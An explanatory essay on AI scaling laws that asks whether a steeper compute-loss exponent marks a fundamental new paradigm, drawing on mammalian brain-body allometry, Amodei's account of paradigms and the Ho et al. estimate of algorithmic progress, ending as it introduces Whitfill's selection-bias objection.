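# Is a steeper scaling curve the mark of a new AI paradigm? Exponent changes and constant-factor gains

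## Scaling curves, exponents and compute multipliers

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and it predicts better the more computing power its developers use to train it. The improvement is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to a series of small training runs and forecast the result of a much larger one. New methods change the curve that this formula describes. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, reaches a given quality of prediction with far less computation than the designs it replaced. A new method might reduce the computation needed by the same factor at every size of training run, so that a job that took 3,000 processor-hours now takes 1,000 and one that took 3 million takes 1 million. Or it might make the curve steeper, so that the factor grows as the runs get larger. To judge whether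 steepening separates a fundamental insight from ordinary engineering, we need to know what the numbers in a scaling law stand for and how researchers calculate a saving from two curves.

### Compute, loss and the shape of the curve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a shortcut for estimating it that is still standard: six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, each parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the correction is calculated. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens,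 therefore took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Loss is the model's average prediction error on text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A loss of 3 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 per cent.

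The usual scaling law connects the two:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here L is the loss after training with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that the curve approaches and never passes. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains: several words could follow almost any half-finished sentence, and no amount of computing tells a model which one the writer chose. The other two numbers govern the part of the loss above the floor. Subtract E, take logarithms, and the law becomes the equation of a straight line, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

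log(L − E) = log A − γ·log C

The exponent γ is the steepness of that line. A sets its height, so changing A moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. Plotting the raw loss, without subtracting E, makes the line flatten out towards the floor, though many published graphs show it as straight anyway. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor when fitting the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, changed the fitted exponent against model size by nearly a factor of two.

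The formula assumes that a developer divides the compute budget between model size and amount of training text in the way that gives the lowest loss, a split researchers call compute-optimal. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that an earlier model, Gopher, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as many tokens for the same compute. They built Chinchilla to test this, and it outperformed Gopher.

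### How small the exponents are

Kaplan and colleagues got a compute exponent of 0.050 by fitting their curve without a floor, although they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Later work has found similar values. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published exponents, in which nearly all the fits without a floor are close to 0.05: 0.048 for GPT-3, 0.048 for a 2024 DeepSeek study, and about 0.05 for the Chinchilla data.

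With an exponent of 0.050, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that if accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely meet powers above three. The essay also notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. On Kaplan's curve, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about a fifth. People who used those models noticed a large difference, so small changes in loss evidently matter.

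Fits that include a floor give larger exponents, because they describe only the part of the loss that compute can remove. The Chinchilla fit has a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.154, so halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times more compute. No amount of compute would halve the whole loss from 3 to 1.5, because 1.5 is below the floor. According to *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), ignoring the floor multiplies the exponent by 1 − E/L, where E is the floor and L is the loss. At a loss of 2.5, this turns 0.154 into 0.05, so both exponents can describe the Chinchilla data.

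An exponent means little without its floor, and researchers disagree about the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports exponents from 0.048 to 0.074 for a single set of training runs, depending on the upper limit set on the floor in the fit. Anyone who compares exponents from different papers is quite likely comparing fitting procedures.

### From two curves to a multiplier

Small exponents also make loss a poor measure for comparing methods. On a curve with exponent 0.050, a method that needs only a third of the compute to reach a given loss has a loss only about 5 per cent lower at equal compute, which looks like a small gain. Researchers therefore convert differences in performance into differences in compute.

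Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert a performance improvement into a compute multiplier, which they call the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a new method improves on the old one at the same training compute C, and the old method would need an estimated compute C′ to do equally well, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one.

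Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, and calculated each gain at the one scale its inventors had reported. They warned that the gain depends on the family of models. It also depends on the test. They estimated that the human-feedback training behind OpenAI's InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks. People arguing about exponents mostly avoid this problem by measuring loss, but this leaves out abilities that loss does not capture.

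A compute saving measured at one scale doesn't show whether it grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the same loss as the old method with compute C. If f(10^20) = 4, the new method matches an old run of 10^20 FLOP with 2.5 × 10^19. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and f is undefined until it is specified.

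To find f, researchers train a series of models of increasing size with each method, pick a loss, read off the compute at which each curve reaches it, and divide one figure by the other. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, interpolated between neighbouring runs within the range they had trained and relied on the fitted laws beyond it. The extrapolated multipliers are weaker evidence, because a multiplier for a budget at which nobody has trained both models is a forecast.

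### When the gain is constant and when it grows

Suppose that the two methods share a floor. The old one follows E + A·C^(−α) and the new one E + B·C^(−β). The definition of f puts the old method at compute C and the new one at C/f on the same loss, and E cancels:

A·C^(−α) = B·(C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is the constant (A/B)^(1/α). On logarithmic axes the two lines are parallel, with a constant horizontal distance between them. This is called a constant-factor or scale-invariant gain. If the new exponent β is larger, f grows as a power of compute, and the lines cross and then diverge. Below the crossing point f is less than 1 and the new method is worse, so a researcher with a small compute budget could reasonably reject a method with a better exponent after testing it.

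Some papers express the gain in terms of the new method's compute instead of the old one's. They compare the same two runs, but the power becomes β/α − 1. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve*, which is about recommender systems, uses this version: if a new model's exponent is k times the baseline's, the baseline needs C^k to match what the new model does with C, so doubling the exponent means squaring the compute. That result holds only if compute is measured in multiples of its value where the curves cross, because squaring the same amount of compute gives different results in different units.

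### An exponent of 0.055 against an exponent of 0.050

Suppose a method raises the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055 and performs as well as the old method at the starting budget. Ignoring floors, f is raised to the power 1 − 0.050/0.055, or about 0.091. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.091, or about 1.23. The table compares this method with one that leaves the exponent unchanged but cuts the compute needed to a third.

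| Compute, as a multiple of the starting point | Gain from the steeper curve | Gain from the constant saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 2.85 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.51 | 3 |

The steeper curve catches up with the shallower one after compute has grown about 177,000-fold. *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate at which catching up would take nearly nine years. Epoch AI also estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

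An exponent gain of this size is realistic. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, CompleteP, a 2025 scheme for setting up networks before training, raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056. Starting from parity can slightly understate the steeper curve's advantage, because a method can improve both the height and the slope of the line. With a head start of 1.5, the same exponent reaches a threefold gain after compute grows by a bit more than three orders of magnitude. A much larger change, such as doubling the exponent from 0.05 to 0.10, makes f grow as the square root of compute, so f passes three once compute has risen ninefold. A method's value therefore depends on how far the slope moved, where the curves cross and how much larger training runs will get.

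### When the floors differ

The derivation assumed that both methods have the same floor, E. This must be true if E is the entropy of the text, so Gundlach and colleagues used a single value for all the architectures they compared. But fitted floors sometimes differ. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by refining many tokens at once instead of writing them in order, and found scaling exponents similar to those of ordinary language models but a higher irreducible loss. The same text cannot have two entropies, so such a gap must come from the method or the fit.

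If the new method has the lower floor, its curve falls below the old method's floor at some budget. Beyond that budget, the old method cannot match the new one with any amount of compute, so no finite multiplier exists. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the function is undefined.

The approach to that point matters more, because f rises steeply there even when the exponents are equal. Suppose two methods have the same A and the same exponent, Chinchilla's 0.154, but the new method's floor is 0.1 lower. The gain is about 1.9 when the old method's loss is 1.0 above its floor, 14 when it is 0.2 above, and 90 when it is 0.1 above. On a plot of multipliers against compute, Chen and colleagues read a flat line as a constant improvement and a rising line as an exponent improvement. This rule works for them because they fitted every architecture with a shared floor. In general,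 a rising line shows only that the gain grows with compute, and a better exponent is one possible cause.

### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine algorithmic progress and hardware spending into one quantity, effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw computation that would have been needed for the same performance without algorithmic innovation. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2. Algorithms also improved threefold a year for four years, which multiplies that figure by about 80, so effective compute rose by a factor of roughly 800,000.

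Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the 80 holds at every scale. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter explicitly calculates effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute, assuming that the old and new lines are parallel. If the slope changed as well, the efficiency gain depends on the size of the run. With the exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, a threefold gain in a run of 10^18 FLOP would become a fifteenfold gain in a run of 10^25, so a forecaster who used the threefold figure for the larger run would understate its effective compute by a factor of five.

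The assumption also determines how much testing a new method needs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that one experiment would be enough to measure a gain known in advance to be scale-independent, whereas a scale-dependent gain must be measured at many scales. Nobody knows in advance which kind a gain is. *The Scaling Paradox* nevertheless treats parallel lines as a fact about progress so far. It says that a year of algorithmic refinement makes the constant about three times lower but leaves the scaling behaviour as bad as it was, and that computer scientists would not be impressed by someone who kept reducing the constant in an exponential-time algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gain that grows with compute for at least one historical change, the move to the Transformer, so this description does not fit all past progress.

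## The proposal that a new paradigm should steepen the curve

Computer scientists' habit of ignoring constant factors suggests a way to classify AI research. Under this slope criterion, a method is a fundamental insight if it raises the exponent of the scaling law, and engineering if it only saves a fixed multiple of compute, however large. The criterion is attractive because people who disagree about an idea's importance could settle the question by measuring the exponent.

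### Why the difference between an idea and a refinement matters

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can, arrived without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic AGI" and put the chance of it above 10 per cent. Researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, could start on prosaic AGI immediately, because they already know roughly what a scaled-up and polished version of known techniques would look like. They have less to go on if AGI depends on an undiscovered idea, although Christiano expected much of the work to carry over.

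Whether AI has stayed prosaic since then depends on what counts as qualitatively new. Christiano gave no test, but mentioned model architectures and optimization strategies as details that developers would fill in along the way. The Transformer looks like one of those details, since it is a model architecture that appeared a year later. It looks like a fundamental insight under the slope criterion, however, because Gundlach and colleagues found that its exponent differs from that of the LSTM, an older design. They found little difference in scaling for many other innovations.

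Governments might care about the exponent for another reason, which doesn't depend on whether an idea was profound. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Its drafters also wanted to restrict algorithmic research because they worried that better algorithms would weaken the cap. If most algorithmic gains grow with compute, they are smaller under a cap than they look in the largest training runs, and the case for restricting research is weaker.

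### Sutskever's graph of brains and bodies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration of this idea at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver. He argued that pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, will end because developers keep adding compute but have only one internet to collect text from. He listed possible successors, including AI agents, synthetic data and models that compute for longer before they answer, then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in mammals.

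Both axes were logarithmic, so the slope of a line on the graph is an exponent, as it is on a scaling plot. Most mammals lie close to one line, and Sutskever said non-human primates do basically the same thing. Humans and extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals, which the talk called hominids (biologists usually say hominins), follow a line with a different slope. In a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever calls this a precedent, an example of biology "figuring out some kind of different scaling". He added that what AI developers have scaled so far is only the first thing they learned how to scale.

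That is a more modest claim than the slope criterion. The hominid line is steeper, but Sutskever did not say so in the talk. Nor did he say that the next AI method would need a larger exponent against compute, or that exponents separate deep ideas from shallow ones. Some readers went further. *An observation on self-play*, a commentary on the talk, suggests from the steeper line that something qualitatively different happened in human evolution, and infers that machine learning has identified only the first of several scaling laws. It connects the graph to a 2017 talk in which Sutskever suggested that competition within the tribe drove up human intelligence, and that AI agents might improve similarly by competing with each other.

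One exception is enough for Sutskever's purpose. If a relation that holds across mammals can change in one lineage, the present AI scaling law may not be permanent either. The slope criterion depends on a much stronger claim about biology, that changes in slope mark the important transitions and changes in the line's height are minor adjustments.

### Testing the comparison on mammals

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, fitted lines of this kind to more than 1,400 living and extinct species, letting the slope and height change at different branches of the family tree. They found 29 shifts, 16 of which involved the slope. Most of the early slope changes, all of them upward, fall close to the mass extinction of 66 million years ago, after which mammals spread into new ways of life. The ancestral slope is 0.51, so a species with twice the body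 mass has a brain about 42 per cent heavier. Among great apes the slope fell to 0.23. Among hominins it rose to 1.10, the highest value in the data, so doubling body mass more than doubles brain mass. So far this supports Sutskever, and it seems to support the slope criterion too.

Applied to other mammals, the slope criterion would count bats as a new paradigm but not dolphins. Bats, marsupials, shrews and several groups of rodents all moved to steeper but lower lines than their ancestors, and they have some of the smallest brains for their size among mammals. Dolphins have some of the largest, yet their line moved up in several steps without a significant change in slope (0.53, compared with the ancestral 0.51). For a 60-kilogram animal, the ancestral line gives a brain of about 56 grams, the dolphin line about 820 grams and the hominin line about 870 grams.

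A slope can also change for reasons that have little to do with brains. Baboons, macaques and their close relatives have a shallower slope (0.43) than colobus monkeys (0.67) because their body sizes vary far more while their brain sizes vary only slightly more. Smaers and colleagues link this to some of them living on the ground and others in trees. Seals and sea lions have a slope as low as the great apes'. A California sea lion's brain is half the size of that of a polar bear of similar weight, but it has 3.6 times more volume in the regions biologists link to higher cognition, relative to the regions for basic functions.

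The hominin slope is uncertain. It comes from 11 species, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.46. *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, a commentary on the study, points out that the data are average brain and body masses for a handful of hominin species. It makes this point to dispute a related result, that hominin brains grew while bodies shrank, but the slope was calculated from the same averages. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* found no evidence of a change of slope among primates. Its best model has a common slope of 0.56 and two shifts in the height of the line.

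Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, questioned whether the relation between brain and body mass is a straight line at all. Using 1,504 mammal species, they found that it bends even on logarithmic axes, because brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large animals than in small ones. The slope falls by about 0.04 with every tenfold increase in body mass, so a straight line fitted to small animals will tend to be steeper than one fitted to large animals, even when both groups lie on the same curve. A single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a similar bend across 4,679 animal species, from bees to blue whales. For a sperm whale, whose brain weighs about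 7.8 kilograms, the straight line predicts about 12 kilograms and the curve about 7.

Curvature does not explain the hominin slope, however. Hominins weigh about as much as great apes, so both groups sit on the same part of the curve, and a bend that flattens the slope in large animals could hardly produce a slope of 1.10. Venditti and colleagues compared whole orders, which groups humans with the other primates, and they estimate that relative brain mass changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. This looks more like a rapid departure from the general relation than a second relation with its own exponent. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues found that hominin brains grew mainly within the lineages of single species, so a line through species averages may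 reflect the passage of time as much as any rule connecting brains to bodies.

AI researchers can make the same mistake with straight lines. Ignoring the floor in the Chinchilla fit gives a slope of about 0.067 near a loss of 3 and about 0.024 near a loss of 2, on the same curve. If one group tested a new method in small runs and another tested the old method in large ones, the new method's curve could look nearly three times steeper even if the method were no better.

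The two kinds of graph also differ in what their axes represent. Developers use compute to lower the loss, whereas body mass is not a resource that animals use to get bigger brains, and brain mass is not a measure of performance. Sutskever's graph is a fair illustration that exponents can change, but a poor guide to what a change would mean in AI.

### What makes an exponent valuable

The case for the slope criterion is stronger without the comparison to brains. Suppose a company has a method that needs only a third of the usual compute. A rival can match it by using three times as much compute now, or by waiting less than ten months if its compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

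A better exponent is much harder to match this way because its advantage grows with scale. Halving the loss on Kaplan's curve requires a millionfold increase in compute, which takes ten years at that rate of growth. With twice the exponent, it would require only a thousandfold increase, which would take five years. The next halving would take another ten years on the old curve and another five on the new one, so the gap between the two methods would grow from five years to ten.

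Computer scientists usually classify an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of its input, n, and ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes n² steps is faster than one that takes 100n steps for inputs smaller than 100, but for an input of a million it takes 10,000 times as long. On a computer a thousand times faster, the n² algorithm could handle inputs about 32 times larger in the same time, while the 100n algorithm could handle inputs a thousand times larger, so better hardware widens the gap between them. It is therefore natural to attribute constant-factor gains to the machine and the programmer, and a better exponent to the idea behind the algorithm.

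*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) applies this reasoning to attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the tokens before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation these comparisons require, and the essay argues that constant-factor savings cannot ultimately overcome this quadratic growth. But it also concedes that they "buy you a surprising amount". By its account, methods that cut the memory traffic of attention by a large constant factor took models from texts of thousands of tokens to texts of hundreds of thousands. Newer methods read only some of the earlier tokens. Choosing those tokens still takes a quadratic amount of computation, so this is another constant-factor gain that leaves the exponent at two, yet the essay predicts that it will extend the usable length to more than 10 million tokens.

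### Amodei's alternative: a new thing to scale

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word "paradigm" differently. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes three dynamics of AI development. The first is the scaling law. The second is "shifting the curve", which covers everything that makes training more efficient, including new hardware. Amodei wrote that companies often find compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10.

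The remaining dynamic, "shifting the paradigm", happens when developers change what they scale or add a new kind of scaling. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, to teach them to reason in steps before answering.

This account does not require a steeper curve. Reinforcement learning has its own budget, so a paradigm in Amodei's sense adds an axis to the graph, and the slope along the old axis may not change. The new method can still look steep for a while, but this may only mean that developers are at the beginning of its curve. Amodei observed that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. If both kinds of training followed power laws with the same exponent, every tenfold increase in spending would bring the same proportional improvement.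 That increase would cost $0.9 million at this early stage and $900 million for a method that already consumed $100 million.

Amodei also thought a model could belong to a new paradigm without being especially inventive. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released V3, an ordinary pre-trained model, and R1, which added reinforcement learning and attracted most of the attention. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation, mostly because of its efficient engineering. He found R1 much less interesting because it essentially replicated what OpenAI had already done.

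A system's novelty can also be judged without scaling curves. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* judges it by how far back in a family tree of AI methods the system shares an ancestor with today's language models. A system that shared only neural networks with them would be a bigger departure than one that also used Transformers. The essay argues that past paradigms were useful because they allowed scaling to continue after an older approach had stopped improving with more compute, and that the next one will probably start wherever language models stall and progress at the same rate. A yearly rate of progress is not a scaling exponent, but the essay clearly expects continuity. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* similarly describes architecture research as removing bottlenecks that would otherwise halt scaling. On either view, a method could be indispensable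 because it extended the existing scaling curve by a few orders of magnitude without changing its slope.

### A large constant against a small change of slope

One weakness of the comparison with running time is that asymptotic analysis deals with inputs of unlimited size, and nobody has unlimited compute. If two methods start out equal, raising the exponent of one from 0.050 to 0.055 gives it a tenfold advantage, the size of Amodei's largest multipliers, only after compute has grown by eleven orders of magnitude. At fourfold a year, that takes about 18 years. A developer who could have either that exponent or an immediate tenfold gain should take the tenfold gain. If the exponent doubled instead, the same advantage would come after only a hundredfold increase in compute, and the developer should choose the higher exponent. A higher exponent eventually beats any constant-factor gain, but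 how soon depends on the size of each improvement and how fast compute grows.

Computer science also has examples of improved exponents that bring no practical gain. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Theorists have found methods with exponents below 2.4, but programmers don't use them because their constants are so large that they would be faster only on matrices too big for any real computer. These methods contain real mathematical insight, so the example is not simply an argument against the slope criterion. A better exponent might be evidence that an idea is deep but very little evidence that it is useful.

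Mathematicians can also prove an algorithm's running time, whereas a scaling exponent is only a fit to a limited range of training runs.

The argument that a rival can match a threefold constant-factor gain by spending more assumes that the rival can still triple its budget. If a company already spends all the money it can raise, a tenfold gain lets it train a model that it otherwise could not have trained that year. Amodei notes that companies typically use such gains to train smarter models instead of cheaper ones.

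### Necessary, sufficient, or only a hint

The slope criterion combines two separate claims, that a method must raise the exponent to count as a fundamental insight and that raising the exponent is enough to count as one. Nobody appears to have defended the strict version, which makes both claims, in print. Sutskever offered a precedent, Amodei defines a paradigm in other terms, and Forethought separates gains that grow with compute from gains that don't but doesn't treat the difference as a mark of fundamental ideas.

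Amodei's account makes it hard to maintain that a new paradigm must steepen the curve. Learning to scale something new seems about as fundamental as AI research gets, and it can leave the old exponent unchanged. A defender could reply that such a change isn't fundamental unless it also steepens the curve, but that would make the claim true by definition, so no measurement could count against it.

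If a steeper curve were sufficient for a new paradigm, some minor repairs might qualify as one. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* describes QK norm, a simple rescaling step inside attention that stops certain internal scores from growing too large. It has little effect on the loss of small models, but the essay calls it vital for keeping the training of large ones stable. The essay suggests that most bottlenecks are probably like this, starting as small inefficiencies that compound with scale. Removing one, perhaps with a few lines of code, would give a gain that grows with compute, and on a plot this could easily pass for a better exponent.

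Forethought gives another reason to doubt that a steeper curve indicates a deeper advance. A gain that grows with compute becomes easier to notice as experiments get larger, so researchers need less judgement to find it. Even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. The discovery of some steep improvements may have depended more on bigger computers than on cleverer researchers.

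A weaker claim, that a higher exponent is evidence of a new idea, is still plausible. If most refinements leave the slope roughly unchanged, a method that changes it deserves a closer look. The strength of this evidence depends on how often mundane changes also alter the slope, which only actual cases can settle. For each case, we need to judge whether the exponent changed when researchers compared both methods over the same range of compute and tuned them with equal care. We also need to judge independently whether the idea was new, because anyone who decides that by looking at the curve will find that the criterion never fails.

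## The 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much training methods have improved. By their calculation, new methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The calculation starts in 2014, with the earliest model whose training compute Ho and colleagues knew, though other papers often date the figure from 2012, when the dataset begins. The estimate matters for the slope criterion because it treats all the progress as constant-factor gains. If exponents also rose during those years, the 22,000 figure combines compute savings from new ideas with savings that appeared only because training runs got larger.

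### A regression on 231 language models

Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. They needed each model's publication date, parameter count, amount of training text and score on one of three standard test texts, and about 231 models had all four. Slightly fewer than half of these were Transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

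They then fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b·t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and t is time in years. The exponents α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates a and b describe how it falls from year to year when model and dataset size stay the same. The formula doesn't include a minimum loss because the data were too noisy to estimate one reliably.

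In this formula, waiting a year has the same effect as multiplying the training data by e^(b/β) and the parameters by e^(a/α). The first version of the paper estimated b at 0.036 and β at 0.040, so a year of progress was equivalent to multiplying the data by about 2.5. It estimated a at 0.004 and α at 0.068, so the equivalent increase in parameters was about 6 per cent. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two factors multiply to about 2.6 a year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves roughly every 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to resampled versions of the dataset gave a median halving time of 8.4 months.

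In the published version, Ho and colleagues revised these figures to 6.1 months from their preferred formula and 7.5 months from all their formulas together, which they summarize as about eight months. Nine years contain 14.4 halving times of 7.5 months, so the total gain is 2^14.4, or about 22,000-fold. Compounding makes this total extremely sensitive to the halving time, whose 95 per cent interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. The total would be 28-fold at 22.5 months and more than 10^19-fold at 1.7 months. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the very short halving times.

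They also caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, although early researchers could hardly have trained the enormous old-style models needed to show one. They add that the extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale, and that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in very small models. The estimate therefore gives no good reason to think that anyone could match a 2014 model with 22,000 times less compute.

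### Their test for changing exponents

Progress might have come through the exponents instead, and some of the formulas Ho and colleagues tried allow for this. To compare formulas, they left out one language model at a time, fitted each formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. The table gives the lowest mean squared error for each type of formula in the first version of the paper.

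| How methods improve in the formula | Error |
|---|---|
| They don't improve | 0.063 |
| Exponents change over time (model 14) | 0.063 |
| Constant yearly gains, with separate exponents for Transformers (model 13) | 0.050 |
| Constant yearly gains and exponents that change over time (model 15) | 0.049 |
| Constant yearly gains only (model 7, the preferred formula) | 0.049 |

Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible. Model 14 predicted no better than a formula without any progress, and its exponents barely changed. In model 15, which allows both exponent changes and constant yearly gains, the constant gains accounted for most of the improvement.

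The result for model 14 is good evidence that a gradual rise in the exponents can't explain the whole trend. The tie between models 7 and 15 is much weaker evidence, because it only shows that changing exponents weren't needed to predict these losses. In the published version, a chart ranks models 13 and 15 above the preferred formula, but the text still says the preferred formula does better.

The fitted rates of change, about 0.001 to 0.01, are also hard to interpret. In models 14 and 15, the exponents change with the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so even a rate of 0.01 leaves the exponents almost unchanged. If the years are numbered from 1 to 11, the same rate would add 0.024 to an exponent, which is large compared with the data exponent of 0.040 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

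Under the slope criterion, rare insights steepen the curve, so exponents should jump when a new method arrives and stay constant in between, rather than change gradually. Model 13 is closer to the right test because it has separate exponents for Transformers, and it predicts about as well as the other models.

### Could the data have revealed a steeper curve?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. A rising exponent is even harder to separate from constant-factor gains. Suppose for simplicity that the logarithm of the loss falls by γ·log C with compute C, and by a further g·t with time t. If γ rises by r each year, the formula gains an extra term, r·t·log C. For models of a typical size, log C is roughly fixed, so this term grows steadily with time and looks just like a larger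 g. We can detect the change in the exponent only by comparing small and large models from the same year.

A researcher who co-wrote a related study of image recognition made a similar point in the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, saying that models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help the analysis substantially. Few researchers have a reason to train such models, because techniques for large models often do worse than older methods in small ones, and nobody was going to spend a 2023 budget on training a 2014 design.

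The change might also be small relative to the noise. If two models differ a hundredfold in compute, raising the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055 changes the difference between their losses by about 0.07 when the loss is near 3, whereas the preferred formula's typical prediction error is about 0.22. Random errors partly cancel over 231 models, but some of the errors depend on when the models were developed. For example, around the time of the first GPT models, developers switched from whole words to pieces of words, which could lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 30 per cent without any change in architecture. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10 per cent.

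Even two very different scaling laws were hard to tell apart in these data. Around 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of that range, the curves fitted by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes, despite their different exponents. Ho and colleagues could estimate the combined effect of using parameters and data better, but they could not tell which had contributed more to progress. A regression with these limitations could easily miss a modest change in exponent.

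Their estimate of what the Transformer contributed has the same weakness. They assumed that it lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which they put at 5.4 per cent in the published version. Ho and colleagues converted this into a compute-equivalent gain of 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 at 10^25. The gain hardly grows over a thousandfold increase in compute, but this result follows largely from the assumption of a fixed percentage.

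### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

A more direct method is to choose a score and see how much compute successive models need to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this using the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They reimplemented later open-source models and found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months. This comparison needs no formula for the loss curve, but it measures the difference in compute between old and new methods at only one level of accuracy.

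The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach several accuracy levels fell. It halved every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy (slightly below AlexNet's), every 5.4 months for 84 per cent, and every 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88 per cent.

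A steeper curve would produce this pattern, but so would a lower ceiling on the accuracy of the old methods, or equivalently a higher floor on their loss. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match today's best.

Language models pose another problem because few of them reach any one score. Ho and colleagues estimated halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two levels of performance, using only a handful of models for each. Epoch AI cites a much stranger result, from comparing two recent models, as a warning. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a roughly 240-million-fold reduction in a year.

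To detect a change in slope this way, researchers would need to repeat the comparison from starting models of many sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracked progress at different levels of capability, but had too few starting models across different amounts of compute to analyse how that progress depends on scale.

### Whitfill's objection: laboratories differ

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction.

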